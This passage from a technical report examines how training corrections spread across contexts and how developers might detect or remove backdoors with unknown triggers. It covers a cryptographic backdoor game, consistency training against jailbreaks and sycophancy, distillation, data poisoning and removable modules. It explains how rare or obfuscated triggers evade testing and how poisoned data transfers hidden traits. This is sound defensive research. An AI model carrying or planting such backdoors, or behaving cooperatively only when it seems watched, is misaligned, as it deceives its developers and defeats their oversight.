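Training also has to vary in the right way. The harmlessness training for Claude Sonnet 4 covered many topics, but mostly in plain chat. Kutasov and colleagues took a model at an earlier stage of training and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the RL tasks, without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present. Even so, the model improved slightly but significantly faster on the tests of agentic misalignment. More topics in plain chat would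 not have taught the model that harmlessness still applies when tools are listed.

A model can apply a trained rule too broadly. When Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, the model began asking for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". Each training example was reasonable, but the dataset contained too few requests where asking was wrong. Examples that show when not to use a behaviour are called contrastive data. They can confine a bad behaviour to a trigger, and they are also needed to keep a good behaviour within sensible limits.

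### Reasons or coverage

Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. Reasons might create structure that is shared across contexts, because "this would deceive the people responsible" applies equally to an email, a piece of code and a medical question. But a dataset that gives reasons may also mention more situations, and that alone might explain its success.

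Good results alone can't distinguish these explanations. In the earlier example of chat and agent tasks, the share of a correction that reached a new context depended only on ns², where n is the number of training contexts and s is the strength of their shared feature. Ten contexts with s = 0.5 give 71%, and so do about 62 contexts with s = 0.2. Researchers therefore have to hold either n or s constant while they change the other.

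Some of the experiments come close to this. Training on test-like dilemmas produced a rate of 15% when the answers only avoided the wrong action, and about 3% when they also explained why. Revising the answers in the advice set lowered the rate from 19% to about 1%. In OpenAI's control, the same conversations had no significant effect under a different reward. The situations stayed much the same in all three cases, so covering them was not enough. But the reasons may not have caused these differences, because the better answers may also have shown better actions, such as openly reporting a problem that the weaker ones had ignored.

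Li, Wichers and colleagues compared the two explanations more directly. They wrote three versions of a spec with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, divided them into many detailed rules. They used the same amount of training data for each.

Both longer versions reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules, so extra coverage helps. Explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model twisted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

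| Spec | Twisted its rules, Qwen2.5-32B | Twisted its rules, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and the values behind them | 2% | 0% |

The advantage makes sense, since a rule is harder to misread when its purpose is known. But giving reasons doesn't guarantee that training will carry over to new contexts. OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AI systems explained why each system had rejected the worse option, yet their effect still faded outside questions like those in the documents.

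The evidence so far favours combining reasons with varied examples, so that the reasons make each example apply more widely and the variety keeps the reasons from becoming tied to one format. The idea that reasons work by creating shared structure is still a conjecture, because these studies measured behaviour and did not look for that structure inside the models. Li, Yong and Bach did look inside, and traced the fall in toxicity to 36 units. A similar study could train models with and without reasons, on few situations and on many, with equal numbers of tokens, and measure the gradient overlap between advice in chat and decisions in agent tasks. If the conjecture is right, reasons should raise the overlap even when the number of situations stays the same.

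## Removing a behaviour whose trigger is unknown

Training on varied data spreads good behaviour to new contexts through the features they share with that data. Prompts containing a rare trigger may share very few of those features, so the training may not remove the triggered behaviour. To correct that behaviour directly, a developer needs prompts that contain the trigger, but can't write them without knowing what it is. Randomly sampled prompts are unlikely to contain it.

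### One prompt in a million

If a trigger appears in one prompt per million and always produces the bad behaviour, the chance of seeing that behaviour at least once in n random prompts is 1 − 0.999999ⁿ.

| Prompts tested | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

A model with this trigger would therefore pass a test of 100,000 prompts about nine times in ten. If only one triggered prompt in ten produced the behaviour, testers would need 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. But a chatbot that receives 100 million prompts a day would get the trigger in about 100 of them.

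Even 3 million test answers would contain only about three bad ones. If a judge model wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand, those three would be hard to find among about 3,000 false alarms. Corrective training on random prompts would be just as likely to miss the trigger.

A planted trigger can be much rarer than this. Three words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form a trillion different phrases. Ordinary users might never type the right one, but an attacker who knows it can type it at any time. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes work from February 2025 on forecasting rare behaviours from small tests, but any such forecast needs some signal in the tested answers, and there is none if the behaviour is completely suppressed without its trigger.

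Training without the trigger sometimes removes the behaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tested this on two models with backdoors triggered by one person's voice. Fine-tuning the speech model Whisper-medium on clean recordings cut the backdoor's success rate to 2.3% or less, even when the recordings didn't include that person. In the multimodal model Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning on an unrelated dataset also used for Whisper lowered the rate only from 46.5% to 32.5% on average. Recordings from another dataset removed the backdoor triggered by the actor Dev Patel's voice whether or not they included him, but removed the one for Naomi Watts only when they included her voice. A developer who didn't know whose voice was the trigger couldn't tell which result to expect.

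### A game between attacker and defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) used a four-step game to work out when a defender can in principle detect a trigger. They had the defender check each input as it arrives because earlier researchers had used cryptography to plant backdoors that no efficient test can find without a triggered input to examine.

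1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers yes or no to every input. The function must belong to a fixed class, such as all the functions that a certain network can compute.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
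4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to work out which.

The defender can inspect the whole function and run it on more random inputs. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose two functions that mirrored each other, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

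The result depends on how flexible the class of functions is, which the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the temperature is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. A suitable threshold can give either answer for one temperature, but no threshold gives yes for the colder of two temperatures and no for the warmer. A class that contains all 1,024 patterns of behaviour over ten contexts has a VC dimension of at least 10.

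With unlimited computing time, the best defender wins with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where d is the VC dimension and Θ stands for a constant factor. Detection is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Rarity therefore helps this defender, although it defeats random testing.

In the proof, the defender records the function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious one. A sample that small has at least an 80% chance of missing every altered answer, so the prediction is usually based only on the original function's answers. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority prediction, and raises the alarm if it differs from the function's actual answer. The rarer the altered answers, the larger the sample can be and the better the prediction.

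With enough votes, the chance of error is at most about 15 × d × ε, where d is the VC dimension. If ε is one in a million, the defender is right at least 98.5% of the time when d is 1,000 and at least 85% of the time when d is 10,000. When d is above about 33,000, the bound no longer guarantees that the defender does better than guessing.

When a class of functions is very flexible, the attacker can choose d inputs that the class can label in any way, label them at random, and then flip the label on the trigger. The result is another random labelling, so the defender has no evidence of a change.

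Large networks are very flexible. The network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random labels for 50,000 pictures probably has a VC dimension of roughly 50,000 or more. By the earlier capacity estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 29 billion yes-or-no labels. If its VC dimension is similar, the theorem guarantees detection only for triggers much rarer than one input in 29 billion. But this is a worst case, in which the attacker chooses both the original function and the distribution of inputs, so many real backdoors may be easier to detect.

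### When computing time is limited

The prediction method in the proof can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders limited to polynomial time, the usual standard for practical computation. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions, and detection is still possible.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can detect backdoors noticeably better than by guessing across the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is broad enough to include practical neural networks. This holds even when the backdoor changes the answer on a single input. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored version contains a modified key that works on every input except the trigger, along with a wrong answer for the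 trigger. The attacker then scrambles the program so that nobody can efficiently work out how it was built. A defender with the original key could detect the backdoor by calculating the right answer for the trigger.

Detection can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf that contains the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one in a billion of them, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about one input in a million that deep. An exception that affects almost no other inputs requires a very deep leaf, so the defender only has to measure how deep a suspicious input goes.

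Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function reaches its answer. A similar defence may work in language models. In a 2024 study reported by Anthropic, a simple probe of internal activity detected when backdoored models were about to behave dangerously.

The researchers use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves cooperatively when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and uncooperatively when those cues are missing. The analogy is imperfect because the trigger in deceptive alignment comes from the training data and the network's design rather than from chance. A defender who relearns the function from samples might reproduce the bad behaviour, since a similar learning process created it. But a real developer has the full training record, which might help as much as the secret key does in the cryptographic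 example. The theorem also covers only functions with yes-or-no answers, and detecting a trigger doesn't remove it.

### Training a model to ignore chosen cues

One way to try to remove a behaviour is to train the model to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests this on sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

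Their simpler method records the model's answer to a clean prompt, such as a direct request for help with a crime. It then adds a cue, such as a role-playing story around the request, and fine-tunes the model to give the recorded answer to the new prompt. The other method works on internal activity. It trains the model so that its activity on the part of the text that both prompts share, after the cue, matches the original model's activity on the clean prompt. The quantity to minimise is the average of

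‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and shared positions, where h is the activity of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model.

For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only cases where the model refused the clean request but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

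| Measure | Before | Matching answers | Matching activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreaks answered, ClearHarm test | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmful jailbreaks answered, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
| Wrong suggestions from users resisted | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

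Matching answers nearly eliminated the jailbreaks in one test, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. These requests looked harmful, so the increase in refusals should be smaller in ordinary use. In Gemma 3 27B, the same method cut the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% without changing the result on XSTest. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce unnecessary refusals.

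A model can learn to give the same answer to two versions of a prompt while still detecting the cue that distinguishes them. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to match its answers in the sycophancy experiment, its internal activity on the two versions became more different. The model may have learned a new response to the cue without losing the old one. If so, later training could bring the old response back.

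The developer doesn't have to describe the bad behaviour, because the training target is the model's own answer when the cue is absent. If that answer is also bad, this training can make the model consistently unsafe.

The developer also has to choose which cues to train on. Training on one cue affects an unknown trigger only to the extent that their gradients overlap. The jailbreak tests used both familiar and unfamiliar disguises, and the combined results don't separate the two. Adding thousands of random cues would improve the odds of covering a broad trigger, such as "the request is part of a story", but would probably miss a secret phrase.

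### Standardising cues before mixing data

Accidental triggers often arise when developers combine datasets, as with the formal vocabulary that makes Tülu 3 write code. Developers could first give every dataset the same mixture of formats and phrasings. The model would still learn each behaviour, but the format could no longer trigger it.

The LaTeX cue in Tülu 3 shows how much information a format can carry. The mathematics dataset behind it, with LaTeX in 23% of prompts against 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, makes up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data, as Murray and colleagues report. If the 0.07% rate applied to all the remaining data, the chance that a prompt with LaTeX came from this one dataset would be

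(0.068 × 0.23) / (0.068 × 0.23 + 0.932 × 0.0007) ≈ 96%

If every dataset used LaTeX equally often, the chance would be 6.8%, the same as for any other prompt.

Murray and colleagues found another format that standardising might deal with. Tülu 3's training data include data-extraction tasks with a distinctive layout and one-word answers. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into that layout without asking for short answers, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed.

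*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a partial version of the procedure, for a model that judges whether prompts and answers are safe. It converts varied datasets into one structure, draws each example's instruction at random from a set of templates, and varies the labels around the text. But the templates deliberately differ between datasets, with strict instructions for jailbreaks and lenient ones for data about answer quality, so a template can still reveal which dataset an example came from.

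Safety examples can work much better when they match the style of the other fine-tuning data. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 instructions in the style of lists or poems, together with 50 safety examples. Safety examples in varied styles helped somewhat for lists, but only examples in the same style as the instructions fully preserved the model's safety for both lists and poems.

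Standardising also discards information that can be useful. In *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026), models learned a task from demonstrations, and experts working alone produced as few as 0.5% of them. Models trained with labels identifying the source of each demonstration found the best path 30% of the time when a prompt asked for expert behaviour, while models trained without labels almost never found it. But the models trained with labels failed entirely when the prompt had no label. Labelling only some of the data made them more robust.

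Some cues can't be standardised because they are part of the content. In the recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the trigger was fish, and reformatting a fish recipe doesn't remove the fish. Standardising also leaves the bad examples in the training data. The behaviour may then disappear from ordinary conversation, as the German did when Clarke and colleagues removed the names, or it may appear everywhere, which at least makes it easy to find.

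The evidence for standardising is still indirect, because Murray and colleagues tested removing and balancing examples but not rewriting their cues. A developer could look for remaining cues by training a classifier to guess which dataset each prompt came from. Any formatting the classifier relied on could then be standardised too.

### Training a fresh network on the old one's answers

Distillation means training a new network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so an ability that doesn't affect them may not carry over.

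Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* on abilities they had chosen to remove. In one experiment, they trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean and tried to remove the Korean. In another, they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on English alone, then trained a bilingual model to copy its outputs almost exactly. The bilingual model then behaved as if it knew no Korean, but relearned the language quickly in later fine-tuning. A model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Two models with nearly identical outputs can therefore differ greatly in how quickly they gain an ability through fine-tuning, as one would expect if a small change to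 a model can hide an ability without removing it.

A developer wouldn't normally have an English-only model to copy. So the researchers took three existing unlearning methods, which train a model to suppress an ability, and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized network. These student networks relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it.

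Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher and then repairing it. The student starts with the weights

(1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

where θ is the teacher's weights, N is a set of random weights, α controls the damage and β controls the amount of noise. Distillation then restores the student's performance. More damage made relearning slower but required more training. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

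Lee and colleagues got weaker results when they tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

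None of these experiments involved a trigger, but the same reasoning applies to triggered behaviour. While a gate is closed, the behaviour behind it doesn't affect the teacher's output, so a student with random weights can't learn the behaviour from that output. The developer wouldn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour, as long as the distillation prompts rarely contained the trigger. A developer could also use the student for detection, by running both networks and investigating prompts on which their answers differed sharply. Distillation resembles the defence in the theorem, which also relearns a function from samples.

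A billion distillation prompts would contain a one-in-a-million trigger about 1,000 times, and the teacher would demonstrate the bad behaviour each time. Those demonstrations may be too small a share of the data to teach the student the behaviour. In the German experiment, 400 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones had no effect. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post, also found that the percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on twice as many of each.

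### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can transfer traits that are not apparent in the teacher's answers. The lists of numbers in the German experiment carried a trait although they contained no German, and Anthropic reports that well-behaved reasoning written by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned. If hidden traits pass to the student like this, distillation might preserve the behaviour it was meant to remove.

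A short calculation shows why the student's starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and a small change Δ then gives the teacher its trait. On any input x, the teacher's score now differs from the student's by about ∇f(x) · Δ. One training step towards the teacher's score changes the student's parameters by

δ = η × (∇f(x) · Δ) × ∇f(x)

To see whether this step is in the same direction as the teacher's change, multiply the two together entry by entry and add up the results:

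δ · Δ = η × (∇f(x) · Δ)²

Because a square can't be negative, each small step moves the student in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has different gradients, so the calculation no longer guarantees this.

Random starting weights are therefore safer than a damaged copy of the teacher, which keeps some of the teacher's parameters. For example, when the trigger is present, the hand-built gate from earlier adds 10 to the score for refusing, while the score for helping is 4. Multiplying the gate's parameters by 1 − α reduces that 10 to 10 × (1 − α)². Distillation on ordinary prompts then restores the other scores but doesn't change the gate, because the gate is closed on those prompts.

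| Damage (α), with no added noise | Added to the score for refusing | Probability of refusing with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 8% |

Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 without noise in the experiment on weapons knowledge. In this example, that setting would leave the backdoor working most of the time, even though the student's answers to ordinary prompts looked fully repaired.

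A different starting point isn't complete protection either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a dataset that made models more favourable to Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. The effect appeared across different models, and the defences tested did little to stop it. But the researchers had built the dataset to carry that condition, and they couldn't produce the reverse, in which mentioning Catholicism would make models more favourable to Reagan. Ordinary distillation prompts would seldom contain an unknown trigger.

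### Confining a behaviour to removable parts

A developer who plans ahead can try to keep an unwanted behaviour in a part of the network that is easy to remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by controlling which parameters each training example can change. Training calculates the gradients as usual, then multiplies them by a mask that depends on the example's label. A parameter changes normally where the mask is 1 and stays the same where it is 0.

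Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied the idea to sensitive knowledge. Their method, called GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a language model. The output of these parts of a layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + …

where E₁ is the core, which is always on, and each mᵢ is 1 when module i is on and 0 when it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module run together. Each step changes the module, but changes the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, a random module sometimes runs alongside the core, so the core learns to work with or without it. After training, setting the virology module's m to 0 removes what it learned.

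The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With one training run, GRAM nearly matched the performance of five separate models, each trained on a different selection of the data. It also resisted relearning about as well as they did, while a model that had gone through unlearning recovered most of what it had lost. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal was more effective in larger models.

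When only half the data had labels, GRAM removed knowledge of a subject better than data filtering did. Roland and colleagues measured how much ordinary training would be needed to predict text on the removed subject equally well, so a lower figure means better removal. The figure was 60% for GRAM and 85% for models trained on filtered data. The suggested reason is that a module which has already specialised in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. General language ability also helps to predict text on a removed subject, so the 60% doesn't mean that most of the specialised knowledge remained. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never trained on a removed topic still scored 65%.

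Anthropic, which helped to develop GRAM, hasn't tested it at the scale of its largest models or used it in Claude, and warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later fine-tuning would preserve the separation, which matters because much conditional behaviour arises in fine-tuning. Their modules held knowledge of particular subjects, and a tendency such as dishonesty might be harder to confine to a module.

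Developers can't label examples of a behaviour they haven't thought of, but they do know which dataset each example came from. Giving each dataset its own module might let them remove a trigger and its behaviour together without identifying either. This would be a new use of the method, and it would work only if the core didn't also learn the behaviour.

### What the developer has to know

| Approach | Knowledge of the trigger | Knowledge of the behaviour | Other requirements |
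|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | It must be among the chosen cues or close to one | None | Good behaviour without the cue |
| Standardising cues | None, if the trigger is a format or phrasing that marks a dataset | None | Access to the data before training |
| Distillation into a random network | None, if the distillation prompts rarely contain it | None in theory, but the experiments removed known abilities | Nearly the cost of training a new model |
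| Removable modules | None | Which examples teach it, for at least some of the data | A decision before training begins |

Distillation is the only one of these options available to a developer who has a finished model and suspects it has a rare planted trigger, but knows nothing else about it. Standardising cues takes fewer resources and suits accidental triggers, but if the model has already learned them, the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

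The hardest case is a trigger that is common in real use but absent from the developer's own prompts. For example, a model might misbehave whenever an input doesn't look like its training data. Distilling it on training prompts wouldn't copy the misbehaviour, but the student's behaviour in real use would then depend on how it happened to generalise from those prompts. If the developer used real users' prompts instead, the student would learn how to behave in real use from the teacher's bad answers. The developer would have to filter those answers out, which requires knowing what the bad behaviour looks like.
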